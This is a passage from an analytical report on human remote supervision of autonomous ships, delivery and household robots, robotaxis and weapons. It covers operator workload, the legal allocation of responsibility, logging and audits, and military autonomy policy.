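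Remote operators could change a ship's route, slow it down or steer it directly, depending on the ship's design. Direct control is most useful near a harbour, but a half-second delay also matters more there because tugs, quays and small boats are close. In mid-ocean, an operator would do better to alter the plan and let the ship follow it.

The best fallback for a broken connection depends on location. A ship in open water may be safest continuing slowly on a predictable course, but in a narrow channel it may have to anchor before the next bend. If its engine has also failed, the time available depends on the distance to shore. A ship drifting at 2 knots towards rocks 6 nautical miles away has three hours, which may be enough for a tug to reach it in a busy strait but not off a remote coast.

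The draft code reflected this by requiring fallback operation in "reasonably foreseeable degraded states". It also called for anchors that work automatically or remotely and towing equipment that a rescuer can connect without a crew's help. Remote control depends on such equipment, since a remote operator cannot drop anchor on an uncrewed ship if someone on deck has to release a brake first.

An operator ashore may also have to respond to other people's emergencies. IMO decided in June 2025 that uncrewed ships should be able to help people in distress and must carry a plan for doing so, according to MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025). An uncrewed ship can't easily lift a swimmer from the water, but it could report a position, shelter a lifeboat from the wind or keep its cameras on the survivors until a crewed vessel arrives. The operator would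 have to divert the ship to help, a duty that no robotaxi company described in its letters.

Trials show that such ships can complete voyages. The Maritime Executive credits a Chinese container ship, the *Zhi Fei*, with the first fully autonomous end-to-end cargo voyage, though one success does not show how often the technology fails. Ships without crews also have nobody aboard to make repairs. In 2021 the *Mayflower*, a small uncrewed research vessel built by the marine research group ProMare with IBM, turned back from its first Atlantic crossing because of a mechanical fault in its generator system, which a crew with spare parts might have repaired at sea. It reached North America the following year, after diverting to the Azores for repairs.

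The number of ships one person can supervise will depend on where the ships are. An operator might supervise several in mid-ocean, where a change of course can wait for minutes, but would probably need to give full attention to one entering a harbour. A fixed ratio of ships to operators would therefore waste operators' time at sea or be dangerous near land. Companies could instead hand each ship to a dedicated operator before it reaches the port approach, while it still has room to stop if nobody is free.

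### Delivery robots on the pavement

A small robot that carries groceries along a pavement is much easier to drive remotely than a car. At 4 miles an hour, it moves less than a metre during a round-trip signal delay of half a second. If the operator also takes a second to react, the robot travels about 2.7 metres before its brakes receive the command, compared with 6.7 metres for a car at 10 miles an hour. The robot is also light enough that a collision will rarely kill anyone.

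A robot can also put people in danger by stopping, however. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street when she found a Starship delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed. She later said that the traffic lights were changing and she had to force her chair up the kerb beside the ramp to get out of the road. The robot was in a stable, stopped condition and unlikely to hit anybody, but it was a hazard to Ackerman because it blocked her way off the road. The university suspended its trial of the robots.

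The robot would not have to fill the ramp to block a wheelchair user. If the robot is 60 centimetres wide and the ramp is 120, the remaining space is narrower than most wheelchairs, although a person walking could step round the robot. In one of the incidents Tandon and colleagues collected, a delivery robot caused a similar problem on a larger scale when it blocked a fire engine.

The operator of a pavement robot has to see more than the path ahead. A camera at knee height may miss a wheelchair user behind a parked car, and a forward view doesn't show who is waiting behind the robot. The screen should mark ramps, narrow passages and doorways, so that the operator knows what the robot would block if it stopped. People nearby also need a way to move it. Many could push it aside, but the person who most needs the space may be the least able to, so it would be better if people could ask the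 robot aloud to move or press an easily reached button.

A delivery robot should not start to cross a road unless it can finish if it loses its connection. A 15-metre crossing takes it more than eight seconds, long enough for the connection to fail while it is in front of traffic. If that happens, the safest course is usually to continue to the far pavement and then move clear of the ramp. Stopping at once makes sense only if something is in its way. The robot must be able to do this alone, even if a person normally drives it across every road.

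Short crossings can add up to a lot of staff time. Suppose a robot's trip takes 30 minutes and includes three crossings, each of which needs an operator for 30 seconds. The robot then takes up 5% of an operator's time, so 20 robots would keep one operator constantly busy. In practice, a company would need to assign fewer robots to each operator, because lunch orders arrive together and a robot waiting for help at a crossing is likely to be blocking the curb ramp.

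### Robots in the home

The remote operator of a household robot can see into private rooms through its cameras. 1X opened orders for its humanoid household robot, NEO, in October 2025. The company planned to have an employee operate NEO remotely for chores it could not do by itself. Joanna Stern tried the robot for the *Wall Street Journal* around then, and a person operated it for every task she saw. 1X said that owners would approve these sessions in advance, and could put parts of the home off limits and have people blurred in the operator's view. These were plans made before the first deliveries, and sessions in customers' homes may work differently today.

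In the Delft theory's terms, a household's wish for privacy is one of the reasons the system should track. A robot that loaded the dishwasher perfectly while its operator read the letters on the kitchen table would fail to track that reason. Acceptable control therefore requires consent as well as safe movement. The owner needs to know when somebody is watching, whether the company keeps the recording and who can see it later.

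An owner's approval of a remote session is not enough, because a visitor, a child or a paid carer may not know that a remote operator can see them. With a visible light or an announcement, they would know when a session starts, and the robot should leave a room if someone there objects. The operator also needs limits on what they may do. For example, approval to clean the kitchen does not cover opening a drawer in the bedroom, even if the robot can do it.

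Privacy protections can hide information the operator needs. If people are blurred, the operator can still see where a toddler is standing but may not see the child reaching for the robot's hand. A better design would include a fast onboard check that detects people near the arms and stops the movement, so the operator doesn't need to see them clearly. This check is easier to build for contact than for subtler dangers, such as a child putting a small object in his mouth.

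If the connection fails or the owner withdraws consent during a task, a home robot should put down whatever it is carrying and then sit or stand somewhere stable, using sensors whose data stay inside the machine. Immediately turning off the video sent outside the home protects the household, but it leaves the robot still holding the object. Cutting the robot's power could be worse, because a two-legged robot needs power to balance. "Stop watching" and "stop moving" therefore have to be separate commands, and the household should be able to give either.

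An employee who directly controls a home robot's arms can handle only one robot at a time. One operator could handle more if the robots did most chores themselves and needed only occasional guidance. But an operator who moved quickly between homes would glimpse many families' lives, and more people would probably have to trust the same employee. Although a larger shared pool of agents shortens the queue for taxis, a family may reasonably prefer a small group of named operators in their home, even if they have to wait longer.

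### How the machines change the operator's job

The danger a moving machine poses in a collision depends partly on its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. For a falling drone, the energy at impact is its mass times gravitational acceleration times the height of the fall, ignoring air resistance. The masses and speeds in this table are illustrative, except for the largest drone's weight limit and height, which come from the FAA's proposal.

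| Machine | Energy (kilojoules) | Where it can wait safely | Operator's most useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi, 2,000 kg at 30 miles an hour | 180 | Stopped out of the way of traffic | Interpreting an unclear scene |
| Delivery drone, 25 kg, falling from 400 feet | Up to 30 | On clear ground | Choosing fallbacks before take-off |
| Largest drone under Part 108, 600 kg, falling from 400 feet | Up to 720 | On clear ground | Keeping the route away from people |
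| Cargo ship, 10,000 tonnes at 10 knots | 132,000 | At anchor, or with room to drift | Acting early and arranging help |
| Delivery robot, 40 kg at 4 miles an hour | 0.06 | Off the ramp and the crossing | Driving it past an obstruction |
| Household robot, 30 kg at 1 metre a second | 0.015 | Balanced, with nothing in its hands | Working only within the household's consent |

The largest drone could hit the ground with four times the energy of the taxi, which is a good reason to confine it to sparsely populated places. The ship has far more energy than either, but its operator often has the most time to think. An operator's time to respond depends on speed, distance and how quickly the machine reacts to commands, so a rule that became stricter only as energy increased would give too little weight to the drone's 13 seconds and too much to the ship's uneventful hours at sea.

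Energy is an even worse measure of the harm the two small robots can do. A household robot has very little energy, but it may be holding a knife or boiling water, and its operator can violate a family's privacy without moving it. A company that counted only collisions would have recorded no harm from the robot on Ackerman's ramp.

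## Who is responsible for a remote decision

When a delivery robot blocks a ramp, its designer, owner and operator can each blame one of the others. The same can happen when someone in an operations centre gives a vehicle a wrong answer. In January 2026, an agent in Michigan answered "No" to a query from a Waymo car about a school bus in Austin, and the car drove past while students were boarding. The agent, the agent's employer, the developer of the ADS, the car's owner and the regulators who allowed the car on the road might each be held responsible. Waymo fills several of these roles itself, but other fleets divide them among separate companies.

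### Tracing one wrong answer

The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for it. The agent is the obvious candidate. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, agents attend lectures on the ADS and its capabilities, so the agent in Michigan probably knew more about the car than the screen showed. It is less clear whether the agent knew that a single "No" could release the car. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, described an agent's guidance as "just one additional input", as quoted in Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents'* (2026). An agent who sees the job that way has less reason to hesitate than one who knows that no further check will follow.

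If an operator's answer is only advice and the ADS makes every decision, the people who designed the ADS are responsible for what it does with bad advice. A company can't consistently tell the Senate that its operators don't control the car and then treat an operator as the main cause of an illegal manoeuvre.

The employer decides how agents train, how quickly they work and what happens when they are unsure. Waymo oversees its agents in the Philippines both directly and through vendor companies. A vendor's supervisor may know which questions agents often get wrong, while Waymo's engineers know what the car does with the answers. If neither group tells the other, nobody knows both, as with the programmers and commanders in the original Delft argument. Waymo says its programme managers and the vendors' supervisors work together on quality checks, which should help if the results reach the engineers.

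The best candidate for tracing is someone at the developer. Its staff chose the wording of the question and decided how much weight the answer would carry against the car's own evidence. Waymo had also recalled its fleet over school buses a month earlier, so they had a warning. An engineer who knew about that weakness, and whose job included deciding what the car should be allowed to do after a "No", would meet the whole condition. But if one team looked after the school-bus software and another wrote the questions, possibly no one met both parts of it.

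An owner other than the developer, such as an investor or a firm that cleans and charges the cars, may know almost nothing about the software. Such an owner can fairly be held responsible for a dirty camera, but would not meet the tracing condition for a badly worded question. A law may still make the owner pay, because a victim can identify a car's owner much more easily than the person who wrote the question.

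Regulators decide what a company must prove before it operates, though they don't choose a remote agent's answer. An official who knew that a wrong answer could defeat the car's safeguards and approved the service anyway could plausibly be responsible for that answer. An official who never saw any figures on agents' mistakes would lack the understanding that responsibility requires, but might still have to explain why the agency never demanded those figures.

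More than one of these people can be responsible at once. A court may divide damages by percentage, but blaming the agent for not looking carefully doesn't make the engineer less responsible for a careless design.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human can be blamed even if they had little power to prevent the failure. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where operators had to make sense of confusing information from systems that other people had designed.

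The aftermath of Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018 is the best-known example on the road. Prosecutors in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators concluded she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and poor supervision of test drivers. Elish's argument applies even when the operator is partly at fault, as long as the blame is out of proportion to the operator's control.

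A remote agent is not in the car when the police arrive and usually isn't legally its driver. But the agent's mistakes are unusually easy to find, because each answer is recorded under a personal account. The employer is therefore more likely than a prosecutor to blame the agent.

After a mistake, Waymo suspends an agent from live work until they complete remedial training. Tesla also withdraws operators temporarily for coaching if an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. This is a reasonable precaution, since an agent who has misread one school bus may misread the next. But if the inquiry ends there, the agent becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for faults that may lie elsewhere in the system. By contrast, Interiano says Aurora investigates how an error came about, which can lead to changes in the tools or procedures. Waymo may do this too, but its letter mentions only what happens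 to the agent.

The main reply to Elish is that corporate duties can prevent the problem. If the law makes the company answerable regardless of which employee made the mistake, nobody outside the company needs to find an individual to blame. The Cruise case ended this way. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and public blame did not fall on the operators in Arizona.

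Holding the company liable is a convincing answer for fines and compensation, but the company can still sack the remote agent. It can also be liable without employing anyone who understands the risk. Avoiding both problems requires a named person who is answerable for the design of remote assistance, and a rule that the company investigates what the agent was asked, what they were shown and how long they had to answer before it disciplines them.

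### How the law defines the remote role

Laws differ in whether they regulate the remote person, the company or only the vehicle.

| Law and status | Remote role | Qualifications | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: Road Traffic Act, amended in July 2021, with a 2022 ordinance | A technical supervisor can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle | Engineering degree or technician's certificate | The vehicle's keeper, even without fault |
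| Germany: remote-driving ordinance, in force since 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial | A remote driver controls the vehicle | Driving licence and training | The remote driver as driver, and the keeper |
| Britain: Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with the main scheme planned for 2027 | Staff of a licensed operator deal with problems during a journey | For later regulations to set | The authorised company for the driving, and the operator for its response to problems |
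| EU: Regulation 2022/1426 on type approval | A remote intervention operator may help but not drive | Largely left to national law | The manufacturer, for approval of the vehicle |
| California: Vehicle Code section 38751, operative since 1 July 2026 | A remote human operator can stop or move a car for emergency responders | Training under state rules | The manufacturer |

Germany regulates the individual most closely. Its engineering requirement supports the half of tracing that concerns understanding, but it is expensive, and a degree doesn't show that someone can read a street scene quickly. The keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle, must make sure that the supervisor's duties are carried out and insure the supervisor's liability as well as its own. A victim can therefore claim without proving who made the mistake.

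German law might not have prevented the error in Austin. The vehicle asks for the supervisor's approval to break a traffic rule only if it has recognised that the rule applies. In Austin, the question was whether the rule applied. If a German supervisor answered such a question wrongly, the vehicle might never ask for permission to break the rule.

British law distinguishes a driver from an assistant partly by whether the person is watching the vehicle. Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle doesn't travel autonomously if a person is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. Someone who watches a car in order to brake in an emergency is therefore part of the driving even if they never brake, while a Waymo agent who waits for requests is not.

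The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, and an individual the company nominates can be liable too. Holding an individual liable comes closer to tracing than only fining the company, but the offences cover what the company tells the regulator, not the quality of each remote decision.

Britain has a weaker legal framework for remote driving without an ADS. The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023), written for the government before the Act, found no express legal requirement that a driver be in the vehicle. It also warned that the law mostly holds the individual driver to account, even for an organisation's failings, which is the same concern Elish raises. It proposed licensing any organisation that drives vehicles remotely beyond the driver's line of sight, and operating without a licence would be an offence. The licence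 holder, called an Entity for Remote Driving Operation, would need a safety case and owe the regulator a duty of candour. The Commission also favoured a defence for remote drivers, so that they would not be convicted for faults beyond their control, such as a failed connection.

Parliament did not create that licence in the 2024 Act. For fleets that combine automated and remote driving, the Commission wanted one licensed operator to be responsible for both. This would prevent a company from blaming the ADS for a remote driver's decision, or the reverse, at a handover.

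International rules deal mainly with vehicles and manufacturers. At the start of 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations planned to vote in June on a global regulation for automated driving systems. Countries have six months to object after adoption, so the regulation, if adopted then, could not take effect before about January 2027. The draft requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and defend a safety case, but countries would decide how to license and train remote staff.

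China's mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles was still in the approval process in July 2026, according to *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026). In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued separate guidelines that require at least one remote safety operator for every three fully automated taxis.

### American states

California defines the remote operator by what emergency responders need. Under a 2024 law summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024), a company must answer its emergency line within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". City officials cited the time limit after the San Francisco power outage, but it did not apply until 1 July 2026, more than six months later.

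One person cannot be aware of several hundred streets in Endsley's sense. The requirement makes sense if it means that the operator can quickly find any car and see its state, and regulators should probably read it that way. Heavy trucks are exempt from the related requirement for a two-way voice device in each vehicle.

The operator must also be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or "cause the autonomous vehicle to move as directed by an emergency response official", which goes beyond giving the ADS advice. If a firefighter orders a car forward and the ADS does not move because of smoke, the statute requires that the operator be able to make it move, but the companies promise that the ADS can reject unsafe instructions. A company has to reconcile the requirement with that promise before a fire, for example by allowing the car to move at walking pace while a responder watches.

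Since July, California police have also been able to cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. SFist's *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (2026) reports that companies must give details of each incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in serious cases. These rules apply to the company rather than the remote agent, so they are among the corporate duties that can prevent a moral crumple zone.

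A further law, SB 1246, will become operative on 1 July 2028. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Companies will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once, and enough staff to respond immediately unless the phone network fails. These duties address what went wrong in the outage. Companies must also report response times and obstructions every quarter, but the official digest lists no requirement to report how often a remote assistant changed what a car did. An earlier version would have required monthly figures on incidents in which remote staff exercised control.

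A 2017 Texas statute treats the owner of the ADS as the operator under traffic law. A ticket for passing the bus would therefore go to the company, wherever the agent was. In its summary of the state's 2026 rules, EMS1 reports that they add licensing and stronger oversight of fleets but mentions no qualifications for remote staff.

Other states are still deciding whom to ticket. Waymo has more than 100 cars in Denver, where one drove through a pedestrian-only farmers' market in September 2026 as vendors were setting up. In KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026), state representative Chad Clifford argues that a Waymo should be "just as ticketable" as any driver. A ticket determines who pays but not who must prevent the next violation, which may depend on a map, a prompt or an agent's training.

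Congress could override much of this. In April 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) noted that the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would expressly override state laws on automated vehicles. The committee considered it speculative whether the bill would pass in that form. If it did, and contained no standards for remote staff, it could remove the state rules without replacing them.

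### Overseas staff and driving licences

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. No other company in Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry uses staff abroad. His office argues that employing agents overseas lengthens delays, puts data under foreign laws and lets people influence American traffic without passing an American driving test. Markey also objects to the loss of work, and told Peña at the February hearing that "the jobs just go completely overseas" after robotaxis replace local drivers.

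Waymo defends itself by saying that it tests agents for the work they do. Besides a certificate for each type of request, agents in the Philippines need a clean driving record, good English and training on the road rules of the places they serve. A senior team in the United States handles emergencies.

Waymo has the better argument on what a licence proves. A driving test covers steering and parking, which remote agents don't do, and the traffic rules of one place. American states have different rules about when oncoming drivers must stop for a school bus, so a Michigan licence doesn't prove that its holder knows the Texas rule. A test using pictures of school buses in Austin would be more relevant. But Waymo hasn't published its pass marks or the error rates of its centres, so outsiders can't check how demanding its certification is.

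A licence rule can also exclude capable people, since someone who can't press a pedal may be excellent at judging whether cones close a lane. Motional's operators all hold American licences except a few who can't get one because of a physical disability, according to a footnote in the report by Markey's office.

The school-bus case is poor evidence against foreign staff because the agent was in Michigan. Markey's office wrote that the case raised questions about whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old information. Waymo requires agents in Michigan to hold a licence too, and its typical latency is lower there than in the Philippines. The remaining question, why the car followed a wrong answer, has nothing to do with the agent's location. The case also doesn't show that agents in the Philippines make as few mistakes as their American colleagues.

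The case also exposes a weakness in Waymo's division of work. Reserving difficult cases for senior staff works only if the ADS identifies them. Having staff in the United States handle emergencies helps when the emergency is obvious, such as after a collision. But the question about the bus presumably reached the agent as a request for information, even though it was one of the most dangerous questions Waymo's cars are known to have sent.

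Markey's strongest argument is that American investigators would find it harder to compel testimony from a vendor's employee in Manila than from an agent in Michigan. The Law Commission recommended banning remote driving from outside Great Britain for a similar reason, at least until countries agree on accountability and enforcement. Its advice concerned remote drivers, who may themselves be guilty of driving offences. An assistant's location matters less if the company is within the country's jurisdiction, keeps full records and is itself responsible for the assistant's mistake.

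California ended up close to this position. The version of SB 1246 before the state senate in April required remote assistants as well as remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a Californian licence. It also required one of them for every three robotaxis, the same ratio as in China's guidelines. If that ratio had applied to Waymo's whole fleet of 3,000 cars, the company would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70.

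Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised the bill for treating remote drivers and assistants alike despite the "vast differences" between their tasks, and argued for performance standards instead. The legislature dropped the ratio. According to the digest of the final law, the location and licence requirements apply only to remote drivers, so Waymo can probably keep its Philippine agents after July 2028. However, the legislature wrote in the same law's findings that anyone "providing remote input" must be in the United States. Tesla already employs all its operators in the United States and requires them to have held an American licence for at least three years.

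Federal law lags behind the use of remote assistance. On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would "soon be introducing legislation" on the location, latency and qualifications of remote operators, with reporting requirements. He also called on NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that he had introduced the bill. His AV Safety Data Act, introduced on 29 January before the inquiry began, is a separate bill that covers miles travelled, unplanned stops and injuries.

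Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in July 2026 that would create national standards for emergency plans, hotlines and digital exclusion zones. Waymo supports the bill. SFist's coverage doesn't mention any provision on the qualifications of remote staff.

### What a record must contain

A company can assign responsibility fairly only if it can reconstruct the decision. All four companies that described their logs in detail say they record what operators do. Aurora's recording starts when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool and includes that person's user ID. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits a selection of sessions each week. Waymo logs every interaction, and Zoox logs every operator input.

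A log of the operator's actions is not enough. If the only evidence from Austin were a user name, a time and the word "No", it would point to the agent whatever had caused the mistake. Detailed records of the operator's conduct and none of the design would build a moral crumple zone into the evidence. A traceable record would also need to preserve:

- *The question:* its exact wording, the answers on offer, the software version and how likely the ADS thought it was that the signals were active.
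- *The picture:* what the agent's screen showed, when the cameras recorded it and which areas they missed.
- *The working conditions:* the agent's certificates, the hours already worked, the length of the queue and the time taken to answer.
- *The effect:* whether the ADS accepted, delayed or rejected the answer, and what it did next.
- *The design decision:* who approved the question and the weight given to the answer, and what tests they relied on.

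These would distinguish between several explanations for the same "No". If the screen clearly showed the stop arm, the agent probably misread it. If glare hid the arm and the agent had no way to answer "can't tell", the fault lies mainly with the design of the tool. If the agent was in the ninth hour of a shift with a long queue, the people who set the staffing would have to explain those conditions. If the ADS had itself estimated a high probability that the signals were active, its developers would have to explain why the agent's answer overrode that estimate.

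Germany already requires some of these records. The keeper of an automated vehicle must store data when the technical supervisor intervenes, including approved manoeuvres, commands sent from outside, and the latency and bandwidth of the network. This data would help investigators establish whether a late message contributed to a mistake, but not who chose the wording of a question, because vehicles don't generate that information.

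Even a complete log can't show what the car would have done if the agent had answered differently or not at all. To find out whether the agent's "No" caused the illegal pass, engineers would have to replay the scene with a "Yes" and with no answer. The log therefore has to preserve enough sensor data and the right version of the software for that replay.

Keeping every record forever would be expensive and intrusive, since the images include pedestrians and the logs track employees minute by minute. A company could instead keep full records of crashes, traffic violations and rejected advice, plus a random sample of ordinary sessions. Reviewing the sample could reveal wrong answers that nobody noticed because they did no harm.

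An outside audit can check whether such records exist and whether anybody uses them. TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit of Waymo is the only such audit that the companies described to Markey. It covered training, working practices and cybersecurity, and checked whether the agents' activities met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

In the second half of the audit, according to Waymo (2025), TÜV SÜD examined the company's safety case programme, the process it uses to argue that its cars are safe enough to drive without anyone inside. The auditors reviewed how Waymo makes its claims, gathers evidence and manages the process, and interviewed staff to see whether they followed the policies. Such a review is not an independent test of the cars, nor does it confirm that each claim is true.

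Waymo's account of the remote assistance audit includes no error rate, no comparison between its centres and no test of how often the ADS rejects wrong answers. It doesn't identify the centre that the auditors visited or mention a surge in requests. Waymo announced the results in November 2025, too early to cover two of the most useful tests, the power outage a month later and the wrong answer in Austin a month after that. AVSC didn't publish its guidance on training and human factors until 2026.

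A more demanding audit of traceability would examine individual decisions. The auditors could choose 100 past answers at random, add every answer connected with a crash or traffic violation, and give Waymo a week to produce the full record of each. For each answer, they would then interview the agent who gave it and the engineer responsible for that type of question to find out whether both knew what the answer could make the car do.

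## How military requirements differ

The United States has no federal standard for the people who assist robotaxis, but since 2012 its Department of Defense has had a written policy on the people who use autonomous weapons. The current published version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). Its central rule is that weapon designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

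### What American policy asks of people

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track them, rank them and steer itself towards them.
- An *autonomous* weapon, once somebody has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human input.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

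The directive deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States explained that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment. A commander who switches on an anti-missile gun in an empty stretch of sea may therefore have exercised enough judgment without seeing any target.

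The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor requires a "human in the loop", though many people believe it is stricter. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out before the 2023 revision, which changed neither point. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revised directive sets requirements without prohibiting any particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, had co-written the 2015 attempt to define what "meaningful human control" involves.

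Most of the requirements concern preparation. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or prompt the operator for more input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces receive them. The armed services must also certify that operators are trained to use their judgment.

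The directive is more specific about the operator's screen than any American rule for robotaxis. The screen must indicate "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform". Under a similar rule, the Waymo agent who answered "No" to the question about the school bus might have seen a notice beside the question that this answer could let the car proceed.

Two of the directive's ethical principles resemble the Delft group's tracing condition. One requires relevant staff to understand the technology, and the other requires staff to remain responsible for its use. Unlike the tracing condition, the directive doesn't require the same person to both understand the technology and be responsible for its use, although its training requirement makes that more likely.

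The directive is also internal policy, which the department can rewrite or waive. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the department to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been active in using armed drones.

### Changes in 2026

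In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until early September, to issue a new version and required a review every year. It also calls for AI that people can control, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. News coverage up to early December does not seem to mention a new text, but the department could have issued one without announcing it, as it did when it revised a related document. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, the military approved new targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. The doctrine states that a person initiates actions in current practice,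 and it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This description of current practice is compatible with the doctrine, which concerns the future, but it offers limited reassurance because the published directive doesn't require the practice to continue.

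The number of weapons under the policy is likely to grow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed forces to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. In its 2021 position, the ICRC proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, and on its use where civilians are present. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

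These restrictions limit a weapon roughly as an operational design domain limits a robotaxi. They would allow a ship to shoot down missiles without a person approving each shot, but not a drone to hunt soldiers by itself, even within a search area its commander had carefully drawn. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban weapons that target people and those that humans can't meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

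Governments have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. The conference ended on 21 November without deciding this.

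The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty is still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one immediately.

About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week.

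In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Only about 100 had wanted binding rules in Geneva, but an "instrument" need not be legally binding, so a state could vote for the resolution and still oppose a treaty. For now, the existing law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them.

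### The requirements side by side

| | Civilian vehicle | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| What someone decides | Whether and how to continue a trip | Whether to use force against a target |
| Who is exposed | Passengers and people nearby | The people under attack, civilians near them and the attacker's own side |
| Main law | Traffic, licensing and product safety law | The law of armed conflict |
| What it does without contact | Continues within its limits or stops somewhere safe | Breaks off, or continues within limits that a commander set earlier |
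| Opponent | Occasional vandals and hackers | An enemy who jams, deceives and adapts |
| Disclosure | Possible for most safety data, within limits on trade secrets | Limited, because an enemy can exploit known weaknesses |

A weapon that loses contact with its operator may be unable to pull over and wait, as a car might. If it is semi-autonomous, by definition it may then attack only targets that an operator has already selected. Just Security explains that in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal.

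A target selection can go out of date. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The commander approved an attack on the formation, not on every tank in the area, so it is unclear whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one. Unlike a robotaxi, which can discard an old answer and request a new one, a drone without a communications link cannot renew its approval. It should therefore abandon the attack when the approval expires, even though the enemy may escape.

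Military systems must also keep working when an enemy tries to disrupt or deceive them. Department of Defense policy lists jamming, false signals and decoys as causes of failure, alongside software errors and human mistakes. Civilian vehicles can be sabotaged too, as in 2023, when activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Those cars could stop and wait for someone to remove the cone, but an air defence battery is useless if it stops working whenever someone confuses it. Deliberate deception also makes a second opinion less reliable, because a good decoy is designed to mislead everyone who sees it, whereas glare on a camera may mislead two robotaxi agents only by accident.

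Military and civilian rules also differ on who should be able to stop a machine. The presidential memorandum is meant to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend. California requires robotaxi companies to be able to immobilise a car for emergency responders. Both rules make sense, because stopping a taxi may save someone underneath it, whereas soldiers may be left defenceless if an outsider can disable their weapons.

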